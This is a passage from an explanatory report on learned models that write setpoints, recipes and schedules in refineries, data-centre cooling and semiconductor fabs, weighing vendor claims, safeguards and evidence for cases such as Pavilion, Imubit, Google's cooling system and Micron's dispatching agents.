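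The amount of research is a poor guide to how many plants let reinforcement learning move valves. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a decade of exploration in the field, but many of the studies, like those on vinyl acetate, use simulators. Gopalakrishnan mentions other trials and projects in progress, including one at a Japanese craft brewery that cut fermentation from 336 hours to 240. He doesn't say whether that system still runs or whether it moved equipment without human approval.

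He also says a typical deployment takes one to two years, although his company advertises that FKDPP can learn in 30 trials. At Yokkaichi, building the simulator, checking the model and having operators enter its recommendations by hand took most of the 18 months from August 2020 to February 2022, and the first closed-loop run took only the last five weeks. A faster learning algorithm would do little to shorten that schedule, so adoption is likely to depend more on how quickly engineers can test a model and how much evidence a plant's managers require before they let it write to the control system.

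## Learned optimisers that write setpoints for other controllers

The Yokkaichi model sends positions straight to the valves. Far more plants use software that sets targets for conventional controllers, which then move the valves. Setting these targets is Level 2 work, and fitted models have done it for decades without a person approving each change.

### Why a better target earns more than a steadier one

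Richalet and colleagues argued in the 1970s that the profit comes from moving the target, and the diesel column from the discussion of soft sensors shows why. The diesel's boiling temperature must stay below 360 °C, but its true value varies with a standard deviation of, say, 2 °C, so the refinery aims for 355 °C, two and a half standard deviations below the limit. If a better controller halves the standard deviation to 1 °C and the target stays where it is, the average diesel is the same and the refinery gains little except fewer bad batches. But the refinery now needs a margin of only 2.5 °C, so it can raise the target to 357.5 °C.

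A higher boiling temperature lets the refinery draw more of the column's contents as diesel. If each extra tonne an hour raises the temperature by 2 °C, the new target allows 1.25 tonnes more an hour. If diesel sells for $50 a tonne more than the heavier product this material would otherwise become, the gain is about $550,000 a year. According to Qin and Badgwell, Richalet's team reported at the time savings of $150,000 a year on one refinery column, from drawing more light product, and $220,000 a year in energy on two columns at a PVC plant.

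The refinery produces the extra diesel by giving up some safety margin. A soft sensor that reads 2 °C low now takes the diesel to 359.5 °C, compared with 357 °C under the old target.

### How predictive control chooses a move

Model predictive control (MPC) is the usual way to run a process close to its limits. Piche, Keeler and colleagues, in *Neural Network Based Model Predictive Control*, a 1999 paper from the software company Pavilion Technologies, set out the problem in a simple form. Let *u* be the input that the controller may change, here the setpoint for the flow of diesel out of the column. Let *y* be the boiling temperature and *r* its target. At each interval, the controller looks for the future inputs that minimise

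*J* = Σ [(*r* − *y*ᵢ)² + (*u*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ₋₁)²]

The sum runs over the next *T* intervals, and *y*ᵢ is the temperature that the model predicts *i* intervals ahead. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises large moves. The chosen inputs must also satisfy two sets of bounds, which do the same job as the clamps and move limits on the furnace:

*u*min ≤ *u*ᵢ ≤ *u*max

Δ*u*min ≤ *u*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ₋₁ ≤ Δ*u*max

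The controller sends only the first input in its plan. At the next interval it takes new measurements and solves the whole problem again.

Suppose the diesel is at 350 °C, 5 °C below target, and the controller predicts only one interval ahead. It chooses the move Δ*u*, in tonnes an hour, that minimises (5 − 2Δ*u*)² + Δ*u*². The minimum is at Δ*u* = 2, which would leave the diesel 1 °C below target. A move of 2.5 would reach the target, but the second term penalises larger moves. If the engineers allow at most 1.5 tonnes an hour per interval, the controller sends 1.5, and the predicted temperature is 353 °C. The next reading is 352.5 °C, because the model was slightly wrong. The controller recalculates from there and chooses a move of 1 tonne an hour. Real controllers predict further ahead, typically for longer than the process takes to settle, and engineers weight the terms to suit the plant.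 Pavilion's objective had thirteen terms.

A learned model supplies the predictions *y*ᵢ. *A tutorial review of machine learning-based model predictive control methods* (Wu, Christofides and colleagues, 2024) formulates the problem with a neural network in place of the physics equations a textbook would use to describe how the process evolves. The objective, the bounds and the search for the best plan can stay conventional.

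The bounds on *u* hold whatever the network predicts, because the search never considers an input outside them, but a limit on *y*, such as the 360 °C for diesel, holds only if the prediction is right. If the network predicts 358 °C when the true value would be above 360 °C, the controller can choose a permitted flow that produces diesel over the limit.

### Pavilion's neural networks

Most predictive controllers use a linear model, in which doubling an input change doubles its effect. Such a model works well near one operating point, but a reactor that makes many grades of plastic keeps moving between operating points, and the same input change can have a far larger effect at one than at another.

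Plants keep years of operating records that cover every grade, but operators and controllers were already correcting the process at the time, so it is often hard to tell from the records how fast the process responds to an adjustment. Deliberate tests make this clear, but few plants will run them at every operating point. Pavilion's method therefore trains a neural network on the records to predict where the process will settle, and fits a simple linear equation to a test at one operating point to describe how it gets there.

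The method joins the two through the gain, the lasting change in output for each unit of input. The software uses the network to calculate the gain at the current and intended operating points, then assumes that it changes in a straight line between them. If the gain is 1 at the start of a grade change and 10 at the end, the controller uses 5.5 halfway. A linear controller that still assumed a gain of 1 would make moves that were far too large at that point. Engineers could also set bounds on the gains, which limited strange model behaviour outside the range of its data. Piche and colleagues say this mattered for winning over engineers who were used to linear models.

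The main example is a polyethylene reactor at Chevron Chemical's plant in Cedar Bayou, Texas, which made 230,000 tons a year. The controller handled 7 inputs and 5 outputs, and some of the gains between them varied by a factor of ten or more. The reactor changed grade every few days, and each change took several hours, during which it made plastic below the prime grade. Pavilion ran no tests. It trained the network on two years of records that included every product, and took the timing from those records and from knowledge of the process.

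Piche and colleagues report that the variance of the melt index, a measure of how easily the melted plastic flows, fell by half, which is a 29% reduction in the standard deviation. The average grade change took half as long, and the reactor's unplanned shutdowns stopped. The controller had been running for two years.

All six authors worked for Pavilion. They took the results from a 1998 conference paper that two of them wrote with a third author. They say linear controllers had only limited success on similar reactors, but they don't report trying one on this reactor. The improvement may therefore be partly due to coordinated control in general, as well as to the neural network.

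### Application counts from 1999

Piche and colleagues claim over 50 industrial applications for their model, in oil refining, chemicals, paper and food. Qin and Badgwell asked the suppliers of predictive control for their own counts, starting in mid-1999. Badgwell and Qin (2002), in *Industrial Model Predictive Control*, a set of slides on the same survey, give these totals:

| Industry | Linear models | Nonlinear models |
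|---|---|---|
| Refining | 1,985 | 13 |
| Petrochemicals | 550 | None listed |
| Chemicals | 144 | 22 |
| Food processing | 51 | 9 |
| Polymers | 17 | 21 |
| Air and gas | 10 | 18 |
| Other or unclassified | 1,785 | 10 |
| **Total** | **4,542** | **93** |

Nonlinear controllers outnumbered linear ones in polymers, where the Chevron example suggests they offered the most benefit. Only some of the nonlinear products used neural networks. Pavilion reported 43 applications of these, and Aspen Technology reported 6 for Aspen Target. Together, these 49 applications made up about 1% of the controllers in the survey. The suppliers also fitted their linear models to plant data, so most of the other 99% also count as learned models under the broad definition.

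Pavilion's 43 doesn't match its claim of over 50. Qin and Badgwell let each supplier decide what counts as one application. They warn that one supplier might count a controller for an entire chemical plant once, while another might count an engine controller once after selling thousands of copies. The counts also leave out systems that companies such as Eastman Chemical developed in-house. The largest linear controller in the survey ran an olefins plant and had 603 outputs and 283 inputs, so a single entry can represent a lot of write authority.

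Aspen Target added a safeguard that many newer systems would benefit from. It combined a linear model with a neural network and calculated a confidence index for the model. When the process moved outside the range of the training data, the software switched off the neural network and continued with the linear model. Badgwell was describing a product of his employer, Aspen Technology, and the slides include nothing about how well the switch worked in service.

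### What a claim to be first can still mean

Neural networks were writing setpoints in refineries, chemical works and food factories before 2000, and simpler fitted models had been doing so since the 1970s. No project from the 2010s or 2020s can therefore be the first in which a learned model controlled an industrial process in closed loop, though it could be the first in some narrower sense.

ENEOS Materials' claim holds up because it covers only reinforcement learning that sets valves directly. Google's claim is harder to assess. In 2018 the company handed the cooling of several data centres to an algorithm. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, called it the first autonomous industrial control system "deployed at this scale", to the best of DeepMind's knowledge. Pavilion's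 systems were running at more sites two decades earlier. Suleyman may have meant the size of the buildings or the energy they used, but the article doesn't define "scale". DeepMind also described the system as a first-of-its-kind cloud-based control system. That claim is more specific, and it is more plausible because Pavilion's customers could hardly have run their controllers in the cloud.

Imubit, which sells optimisers to refineries, calls itself the only commercial supplier of closed-loop reinforcement learning "at scale in a production environment". That claim depends on what counts as scale, since Yokogawa also sells reinforcement learning and ENEOS Materials has run it in production since 2022.

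Academic authors, by contrast, sometimes understate industry's use of these methods. Wu and colleagues write that industrial use of predictive control based on machine learning is "still far from being realized". They may be thinking of recurrent networks that learn a process's complete behaviour over time, whereas Pavilion's networks learned only the steady state it would settle into. If they mean neural networks in predictive control generally, they overlook the 49 applications that suppliers reported in 1999.

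### Training a policy on a refinery's own records

Imubit's product replaces both the model and the search for a plan. The fullest account from a customer is a 2025 article in PTQ, a refining magazine, by Travis Legrande of Big West Oil and Mitchell McCloud of Imubit. Big West runs a 36,000-barrel-a-day refinery in Utah. The engineers first built soft sensors from operating data and laboratory samples. They then trained a deep neural network on the plant's historical data to simulate the process. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train a policy over hundreds of thousands of runs in that simulator.

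The finished policy runs on a computer at the refinery, connected either to the existing advanced process control or directly to the DCS. A separate copy in the cloud lets engineers and operators test changes without affecting the plant. *AI optimisation in closed-loop control* (Tan, 2026), also from Imubit, says that the model uses one to two hours of recent data for each prediction and that the policy produces new setpoints every few minutes.

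A predictive controller compares possible plans at every interval, and its bounds restrict that search. Imubit's policy compares plans during training instead, so at the refinery it only has to calculate an answer. This makes it quick, but something else has to keep the answer within the bounds. Imubit's *Closed-Loop Physical AI for refining and gas processing* says that the plant's engineers set the limits within which the controller writes setpoints, and that operators can take over at any time. Like the furnace's clamps, these limits are dependable only if they are implemented in the plant's own control system.

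The refinery's records also limit what the simulator can learn, and practising in the simulator can't supply information the records lack. Legrande and McCloud warn that if a setpoint has hardly moved in the plant's records, the network can't learn what moving it does. Big West had to change how it stored data before it could start, because its database had compressed away much of the detail.

A related danger is that records show which values moved together but not which caused which. If operators always added steam when the feed turned cold, a carelessly trained model may associate steam with low temperatures and predict that adding it cools the column. *Deep Learning Optimization to Improve Refinery Operations*, by Linares and Spinner of oPRO.ai, which sells a competing optimiser, describes a check for this. The company's software plots how each output would respond to a one-unit rise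 in one input under various conditions, so that experienced engineers can see whether the response has the right direction, size and speed.

The oPRO.ai systems still use an explicit search, as Pavilion's did. One controls a set of columns that separate natural gas liquids. Every minute it reads the state of the process and adjusts 10 inputs to manage 25 outputs. Linares and Spinner report a 4% increase in throughput and more than two years of closed-loop operation. The other system works at a higher level of control, in a plant that removes sulphur from naphtha, a petrol ingredient. It adjusts only two inputs, the temperatures that divide the naphtha among three treatment units, and sends new targets to the existing predictive controllers every five minutes. Linares and Spinner estimate its benefit at more than $4 million a year. They name neither customer, and their own company is the only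 source for the figures.

### The border with production planning

Sending targets to several units at once takes the optimiser towards Level 3. *FCC unit yield improvement with artificial intelligence* (Hwang and Mukund, 2022), written for Imubit, describes how one refinery previously made such decisions. The refinery had a catalytic cracker, which uses a hot powdered catalyst to break heavy oil into petrol and other light products. Every week, planners ran an economic model and chose between processing more oil and converting each barrel more completely. They usually chose more oil and set a target for the total feed. Operators then gradually raised the feed limit in the advanced process control until the unit reached the target. Meanwhile, process engineers and operators adjusted other setpoints by hand as the equipment fouled.

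An optimiser that weighs product values and equipment limits together can revise the trade-off between feed and conversion every few minutes. The planners still supply the prices, but they no longer decide that trade-off. A person who can edit the prices could therefore change how the cracker runs, even without permission to change any setpoint. Linares and Spinner's system has a screen where authorised staff can change the value of an octane point or switch off parts of the objective.

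At this refinery, operators applied the planners' target by changing an upper limit. Software that took over the operators' part of this routine would need permission to change that limit, so a second limit that it could not change would have to constrain it.

### Company counts and customer evidence

Imubit says it has deployed over 100 closed-loop controllers worldwide, in refining, chemicals, cement and mining. The 2025 magazine article reports more than 90 applications in refining alone, while PCNE's *Imubit Launches Closed Loop AI Optimization Solution for Process Industry* gives "over 90" for industrial plants in general. The last two figures can describe the same total only if nearly all of the company's customers were refineries. All three figures come from Imubit, and none is accompanied by a list of sites or the hours each controller spent in closed loop. If the figure of 100 is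 accurate, it is about twice what Pavilion reported in 1999 and a small fraction of the number of linear predictive controllers at that time.

The claimed profit has also fallen, from $0.30–$0.50 a barrel in the PCNE announcement to $0.25 on Imubit's current page. At a refinery of Big West's size, $0.25 a barrel would bring in about $3.3 million a year, and $0.50 about $6.6 million.

Imubit says its controller runs in closed loop on a catalytic cracker at MOL Group, a Central European oil company, and that it began working with Preem of Sweden in 2025. These statements support the claim that refineries use the product, but not the claimed savings.

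Big West's account is more useful because it describes specific problems. The debutaniser column was too small and kept flooding, which limited the cracker upstream. Each operator dealt with this differently. The controller adjusts the heat at the bottom of the column and the temperature of the liquid returning to the top, and throughput rose by 2%. Legrande and McCloud say operation improved within a day or two.

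Their second case concerns the diesel's flash point, the lowest temperature at which its vapour can ignite. The refinery had kept it 5 to 10 °F above the required minimum because the column flooded and staff distrusted the measurements. After the optimiser and a new soft sensor reduced the variation, the operations team itself lowered the target step by step and recovered about 4 to 5 °F of that margin. Richalet and colleagues described the same sequence of reducing variation and then moving the target.

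The customer and supplier produced the article jointly, and it includes no independent check or description of the comparison period. Big West's operators noticed that the controller made many small adjustments at once, and began to do the same on units where the refinery hadn't installed it. This is a benefit, but it makes the software's own contribution harder to measure, because the operators it is compared with are also improving.

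### Google's data-centre cooling

Data centres offer more detailed evidence about a learned model moving from advice to control. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which chillers, pumps, fans and cooling towers remove. The industry measures energy overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by its computers' energy use. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and other overhead use 20% as much energy as the computers.

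DeepMind (2016) announced that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling at a Google data centre by 40%, which reduced the PUE overhead by 15%. DeepMind's graph shows the PUE falling when staff switched to the model's settings and rising when they switched back. MIT Technology Review explains that this system only made recommendations, and data-centre managers decided whether to follow them.

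*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the change to direct control. Operators had found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, and asked whether the system could do it alone. In the new version, cloud software reads thousands of sensors every five minutes. Its neural networks predict how many possible actions would affect energy use and temperatures, and it sends the best permitted ones to the data centre's local system, which carries them out.

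Google listed eight safeguards. Before sending any actions, the software discards those it has low confidence in and checks the rest against the operators' limits. The local control system then checks them again. The cloud and the site stay in constant contact, and monitoring detects broken limits. If the AI breaks one, the system automatically falls back to a neutral state, gradually so that the equipment doesn't jolt. The site's older rules remain available as a backup, and an operator can take over at any time.

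The improvement was 12% at launch and around 30% after nine months. These figures measure electricity per unit of cooling against the site's past performance, so they aren't directly comparable with the 40% from 2016. Gamble and Gao say they deliberately gave the system a narrower operating range than it could have used, which reduced the savings, so it had tighter limits when writing setpoints itself than it had needed when only giving advice.

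They attribute the rise from 12% to 30% to more training data. But the period ran from September to July, so the seasons changed along with the amount of data. One operator described how the system used winter weather to make colder water than usual. A fair comparison would have to separate the effect of more training data from the effect of colder air.

### Two commercial buildings and a better experiment

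DeepMind and Google made a better comparison when they tested the method outside their own buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports trials with Trane, a maker of building-control systems, on the chillers of a university campus and of a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The learned controller and Trane's existing rules ran on alternate days, so that both faced similar weather and occupancy. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

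Every five minutes it chose 12 values, some of them setpoints and others commands to turn equipment on or off. It sampled 100,000 permitted combinations and used a group of neural networks to predict each one's energy use and its effect on 24 quantities with limits, such as temperatures. It rejected a combination if

predicted value + α × (disagreement among the networks) > limit

where α sets how cautious to be. If the networks predicted water at 7.0 °C on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C between them, an α of 2 would give 7.6 °C and rule out the combination under a limit of 7.5 °C. As in predictive control, the limits on the commands themselves were certain, while those on temperatures depended on the predictions. The researchers found that they could not guarantee the latter and sometimes made manual corrections. Trane's building system also ran its own safety checks and could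 alter a command before passing it to the equipment.

The researchers retrained the networks daily on all the data collected so far and occasionally let the controller try actions with uncertain outcomes to gather more varied data. Both practices help a model learn from a few months of records. Trane was a partner in the project and supplied the baseline rules, so an independent replication would still be worthwhile.

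Other teams used simpler models for similar work. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a predictive controller that set fan speeds and water flow in a large commercial data centre. The controller used a linear model that it had learned through small, safe experiments on the running system.

### Learned cooling control by 2026

Jim Gao later co-founded Phaidra, which sells AI control to data centres, and is its chief executive, according to Phaidra's *Breakthrough AI driven liquid cooling management*. New AI servers produce so much heat that many owners cool them with liquid, and Phaidra offers agents for the units that distribute the liquid. The company says its agents use reinforcement learning and language models for tasks such as managing these units and analysing sensor data. It doesn't say which kind of model does which task. This matters because managing the units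 changes the cooling, while analysing the data need only produce a report.

Independent assessments are cautious. *AI cooling optimization* (2026), by Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, finds that suppliers report double-digit savings, but that the figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to savings at other sites. It notes that people still cite Google's 40% figure a decade later. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a research review, reports savings in the low double digits for reinforcement learning compared with manually configured cooling. It also identifies a common problem in the research, which is that studies often report a model's accuracy without measuring any energy saved.

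The potential saving depends on how much energy the building already wasted. Google reports an average PUE of 1.09 for its data centres in 2025. Even if cooling made up the whole 9% overhead, cutting it by 40% would reduce total energy use by only about 3%. The average reflects all of Google's work on efficiency, so it isn't evidence that the 2018 controller is still running.

### Commands sent over long distances

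On pipelines, water networks and electricity grids, the SCADA software writes to a small controller at a remote site over a telephone, radio or fibre link. A write can start a pump, close a pipeline valve or open a circuit breaker. It can also change a setpoint, such as the pressure that a compressor station should hold or the voltage setting of a transformer. The local controller then works continuously to hold that setpoint, even if the link fails.

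Switching commands need different safeguards than setpoints do. Engineers can limit changes in a pressure target to small steps, but a breaker is either open or closed, so they instead require certain conditions to hold before a command takes effect. For example, a pump may start only if its inlet valve is open. Many systems also make the operator select a device and wait for the remote site to confirm the selection before sending the command. This prevents someone from opening the wrong breaker by accident, but it wouldn't stop a model that assigned high confidence to the wrong choice.

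The time available to correct a mistake depends on how much the supply network stores. If a town uses 400 cubic metres of water an hour from a reservoir holding 3,000, and a model wrongly stops the pump that fills it, staff have seven and a half hours before the reservoir runs dry. If a model opens a breaker that feeds a district with no other supply, the district loses power immediately.

Learned models could be useful here even if they can't write setpoints. They can forecast tomorrow's demand for water or, as in CISA's Level 2 example, warn operators of equipment trouble. If a scheduling program uses the demand forecast to start pumps automatically, the forecast becomes part of a command, and an error in it would change the reservoir's level, much as a biased soft sensor changes the diesel.

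The documented controllers are in refineries and cooling plants, so they don't show whether pipeline, water or grid operators let learned models send switching commands. Google's 2018 system is the closest in form, because a distant computer sent instructions over a network to several sites, and each site's own controls checked them. But a data centre is one building with staff and backup rules on hand, while an unstaffed pumping station may have nobody within an hour's drive, so its local controller would have to catch a bad command by itself.

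## Manufacturing operations and enterprise planning

People and machines act on several kinds of record that software at Levels 3 and 4 writes. This is true even though Williams and colleagues' tables of duties give these levels no control actions, and CISA's examples there are mostly reports and recommendations. A bad production schedule may have no effect until the next shift, and a bad purchase order may have none for weeks, whereas a model that opens the wrong breaker cuts power to a district at once. The delays below are rough, since they vary widely between industries.

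| What the software writes | Who or what carries it out | Usual delay before something physical happens |
|---|---|---|
| Production target | Schedulers, who turn it into jobs | Days to months |
| Purchase order | The supplier | Days to months |
| Schedule | Shift supervisors or dispatching software | Hours to days |
| Maintenance order | Technicians | Hours to weeks |
| Quality release or hold | Warehouse staff, or software that blocks the next step | Seconds to days |
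| Recipe value | The machine's own controller | The next batch |
| Dispatch decision | Operators, or transport robots and machines | Seconds to minutes |

### Schedules down, results up

Part 5 of ISA-95 (ISA, 2018) defines the transactions between the business systems and the plant. It has one data model for the operations schedule sent down to the plant and another for the operations performance reported back. In the earlier diesel example, the schedule might call for the furnace to heat 5,040 tonnes of oil a day, and the performance report might show that it heated 4,950. The planner would then add the 90-tonne shortfall to a later day.

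This is a slow feedback loop. ISA counts information as real-time at Level 3 if it arrives within a few seconds of the event, and at Level 4 if it arrives daily or within a few hours of the end of a shift. An error in the upward report also affects production. If a learned model estimated the day's output at 4,850 tonnes instead of 4,950, the next schedule would include 100 tonnes too many, even though the model had no permission to edit schedules.

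Scheduling software can work without machine learning. Wally, Vyskočil and colleagues (2019), in *Flexible Production Systems*, translated an ISA-95 description of a factory's equipment into a planning problem, used a general-purpose search program to find the sequence of steps, and wrote the result back into the ISA-95 model. They tested this method on the rail transport system of a test factory in Prague. The program used logical search over rules written by people and required no training.

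### What a recipe contains

Batch plants also write recipes. ISA-88, the standard for batch control, separates a recipe's formula (the quantities and settings) from its procedure (the order of the steps). It defines four types of recipe. A general recipe describes the product for the whole company, and a site recipe adapts it to local conditions. A master recipe fits it to particular equipment, and a control recipe is the copy used to run a single batch.

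A model that edits a control recipe can spoil one batch, but changes to the master recipe affect every later batch made from it. Many plants have engineers approve each new master recipe but let software adjust a few values in the control recipe within fixed limits.

Other models only make recommendations. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) describes a system that recommends a combination of raw materials for each production run and predicts the product's quality before the run begins. According to the paper, ordinary machine-learning models give no measure of their own uncertainty, which matters to anyone deciding whether to follow a recommendation.

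### Correcting the recipe between batches

Chip makers adjust recipe values from one batch to the next, which they call run-to-run control. *Stability analysis of semiconductor manufacturing process with EWMA run-to-run controllers* (2015) describes the most widely used form. This form assumes a linear relation between a recipe value and the result, and tracks drift with an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which gives older batches progressively less weight.

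Suppose a machine deposits a film on silicon wafers. The film's thickness *y*, in nanometres (nm), depends on the deposition time *u*, in seconds:

*y* = *a* + 2*u*

Engineers know from tests that each second adds 2 nm. The offset *a* drifts as the chamber gets dirty, so the controller keeps estimating it. With a target of 100 nm and an estimate of 10 for *a*, the recipe needs

*u* = (100 − 10) ÷ 2 = 45 seconds

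The batch comes out at 104 nm. Deposition time accounts for 90 nm of that, so this batch suggests that *a* is 14. A controller that believed every measurement completely would chase noise, so this one gives the new evidence half the weight:

*a* = 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 = 12

The next deposition time is (100 − 12) ÷ 2 = 44 seconds. If the offset really has moved to 14, the next film will be 102 nm thick and the one after that 101 nm, with the error halving each time.

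The error halves only if each second actually adds 2 nm. If each second added 8 nm, each correction would overshoot by as much as the error it was meant to remove, and the thickness would swing back and forth indefinitely. If each measurement arrived one batch late, the swings would persist at just 6 nm a second. Such delays are common because measuring takes time, and the 2015 paper analyses controllers designed for them.

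### Estimated measurements

Measuring every wafer would slow production and require more measuring machines, so factories measure only a sample. For the other wafers, a learned model can estimate the thickness from the chamber's temperatures, pressures and gas flows, and the controller uses this estimate in place of a measurement. The industry calls this virtual metrology, which is a soft sensor for finished wafers.

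If the model estimated the 104 nm film at 102 nm, the value of *a* calculated from that film would be 12, the new estimate would be 11, and the next deposition time would be 44.5 seconds instead of 44. If the model's estimates were always 2 nm low, the film would stay 2 nm too thick unless the measured wafers revealed the error. The biased soft sensor had the same kind of effect on the diesel.

*Machine Learning based CVD Virtual Metrology in Mass Produced Semiconductor Process* (Xie and Stearrett, 2021) tested virtual metrology models on production records from Samsung's factory in Austin, Texas. The records had 715 features, about 500 of which were missing roughly half their values. Linear models fitted the data poorly. A method based on decision trees scored above 0.95 on the records used to train it but only about 0.7 on new ones, a sign that it had partly memorised the training data.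 A neural network also scored about 0.7 on new records.

The score is R², the share of variance the model explains. Xie and Stearrett conclude that control based on the estimates could reduce process variation by 70%. That is optimistic, because removing 70% of the variance lowers the standard deviation by only about 45%. The estimate also arrives after the machine has finished the wafer, so the controller can correct only the part of the error that carries over to later wafers. The study used past records and didn't change a running process.

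SK hynix, a South Korean memory chip maker, has used virtual metrology in mass production since December 2022. The software, Panoptes VM, comes from Gauss Labs, a company in which SK hynix invested. Panoptes VM estimates the thickness and refractive index of thin films, and SK hynix says that feeding these estimates into its process control reduced variability by 21.5% on average. Silicon Semiconductor's *Gauss Labs releases AI-based Virtual Metrology solution, Panoptes VM 2.0* gives a later figure of about 29%. Both figures come from the companies, which don't say whether "variability" means variance or standard deviation.

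Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Introduces AI-Based Semiconductor Measurement Achievements with Gauss Labs* reports that the software had estimated results for more than 50 million wafers, or more than one a second. No engineer could approve corrections at that rate, so the loop is almost certainly closed wherever the estimates feed the controller for individual wafers. It is less clear how many of the 50 million led to a correction. Silicon Semiconductor credits the link to process control for the 29%, but also says that SK hynix "plans to expand the application" to process control, perhaps referring to etching.

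Panoptes VM also updates its own models as the equipment changes. Some updating is necessary, since *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) lists drift and the shortage of measured wafers among the main unsolved difficulties of virtual metrology. But with frequent updates, the model now correcting the recipe is not the one an engineer tested last month. In a white paper for the industry's technology roadmap, Orji, Obeng and colleagues used a survey of process-control users and managers to examine why more factories had not adopted virtual metrology. SK hynix's scale therefore shouldn't be taken as typical.

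### Choosing the next job at a chip factory

Scheduling assigns jobs to machines ahead of time, while dispatching picks the next job when a machine becomes free. The difference matters in a chip factory, or "fab", because a wafer may go through hundreds of steps and a single breakdown can make the morning's schedule useless.

*Supporting Fab Operations Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sood, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) describes how Micron, an American memory-chip maker, uses trained agents to influence dispatching. When a machine is idle, a conventional rule scores each waiting job by a weighted sum of several factors, and the job with the highest score goes next. Engineers used to set the weights by hand, but the agents now set them to suit the work waiting at each machine.

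The agent doesn't select jobs itself, but changing the weights can change which job goes first. Suppose the rule considers only urgency and whether the machine is already set up for the job. Job A rates 0.9 for urgency and 0.2 for setup, and job B rates 0.4 and 1.0. With weights of 0.7 for urgency and 0.3 for setup, A scores 0.69 and B scores 0.58, so A goes first. If the weights change to 0.4 and 0.6, A scores 0.48 and B scores 0.76, so B goes first.

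The engineers still choose the agents' reward, for example how much throughput matters compared with the time each wafer spends in the fab. Training used nearly two months of real scheduling data, with the last two weeks kept for evaluation. At first the agent ran in "shadow mode", suggesting changes and predicting their results. Engineers then decided shift by shift whether to follow the suggestions, and eventually the agent ran autonomously, making dispatching decisions without approval for each one. The programme of the trade show SEMICON Taiwan likewise describes a Micron talk about agents that "autonomously tune fab scheduling parameters".

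The evidence for its benefit is weaker. Sood and colleagues report that more wafers passed through the bottleneck machines, but their chart of gains per shift shows zero for any shift in which the agent made no difference or made things worse, so it can't support their claim of "virtually no downsides". Seven of the nine authors worked for minds.ai, which supplied the software.

GlobalFoundries, another chip maker, uses software from the same supplier. According to IndustryWeek's *How GlobalFoundries Tames AI For Real Gains* (2026), the software predicts when a machine will finish its current lot and signals the existing dispatching system to start moving the next one, so that the machine spends less time waiting. A five-minute wait takes up less than 1% of a 12-hour process but about 17% of a 30-minute one. GlobalFoundries' chief manufacturing officer, Pradip Singh, says a pilot on 100 machines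 in Malta, New York, raised productivity by 1.5%. The company then introduced the software widely at its Singapore plant.

A dispatch decision can be hard to reverse even though it changes only a queue, not a recipe. Some wafers must enter the next machine within a few hours of the last step, before exposure to air damages them. An agent that sent too many of these wafers forward together could ruin some of them by making them wait too long. Micron's agents receive their reward for efficiency only if they don't increase breaches of these limits.

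### Whether learning is the right tool

The best-known gains in this field come partly from mathematical optimisation, which searches for a good schedule instead of learning a policy. Semiconductor Engineering's *Using ML For Improved Fab Scheduling* reports an 8.7% increase in throughput at a Seagate factory in Northern Ireland, where a fab-wide scheduler from the software supplier Flexciton resets priorities every few minutes using predicted waiting times. *Advanced Production Scheduling in a Seagate Technology Wafer Fab* (Kopanos, Xenos and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Seagate and Flexciton, describes their scheduler there as mathematical optimisation. Part of the gain may also reflect a weak baseline, since human dispatchers tended to favour machines close to their workstation.

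In *About AI-Based Real-Time Dispatching as Compared to Optimized Scheduling in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Lendermann (2024) urges caution about learned dispatching and sees more potential for the same techniques in scheduling. A scheduler has minutes or hours to compare plans and let people inspect them, whereas a dispatcher must decide as soon as a machine is free.

Much of the other work is at an earlier stage. Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs*, tested learned dispatching in simulation with industrial data, including at the German chip maker Infineon. Yedidsion, Norman and colleagues (2025), in *Productization of Reinforcement Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, describe a commercial product from Applied Materials. Its agent sends a release plan to the fab's dispatching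 system, with fail-safes against costly errors, but the paper gives no results from a working fab.

Outside chip making, *Reinforcement Learning-Based Production Scheduling in an Industry-Based Coating Scenario* (2026) reports that a learned scheduler balanced setup times and due dates better than standard rules did in a model of a coating plant. The researchers had not yet compared it with human schedulers, which is the more relevant comparison in most factories.

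### Lenovo's laptop factory

Lenovo's largest laptop factory, in Hefei, China, is the most detailed public example of scheduling with machine learning. *Reinforcement Learning Greatly Improves Production Efficiency in Large Manufacturing Plants*, published by INFORMS, an American operations research society, describes the task. Twice a day, planners had to assign more than 6,000 orders, for over 200,000 laptops, to 43 assembly lines. Each line could build only some of the models, and urgent orders had to go first.

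Lenovo's researchers trained a neural network by reinforcement learning. Its encoder turns the orders and production lines into a numerical summary, which its decoder uses to assign orders to lines. A mask removes forbidden choices before the network picks one. If line 12 can't build a certain model, the mask sets the probability of that assignment to zero, whatever the network's weights are. The mask works like the bounds on a predictive controller's inputs, and it enforces only the constraints that have been listed.

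*Lenovo Schedules Laptop Manufacturing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a 20% smaller order backlog and a 23% better fulfilment rate. It also reports that scheduling time fell from six hours to 30 minutes, while King (2021), in *Lenovo Puts AI to Work on Production Planning*, gives the new time as 90 seconds. Both could be right if the shorter time covers only the calculation.

The paper also credits the system with $1.91 billion of extra revenue in 2019 and $2.69 billion in 2020. Demand for laptops rose sharply in 2020 as people began working from home, so a reliable estimate would have to separate the effect of better scheduling from that of more orders. These revenue figures also don't show how much profit the system added.

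King reports that workers can set the system's priorities, such as the production goals for individual parts of the factory. Neither he nor INFORMS says whether a planner must approve a schedule before the lines follow it, so the Lenovo case can't be classified as either a recommendation or a closed loop. Even if a planner does approve the schedule, she can hardly check 6,000 assignments one by one, and is more likely to look at totals and late orders and accept the rest of the network's output unchecked.

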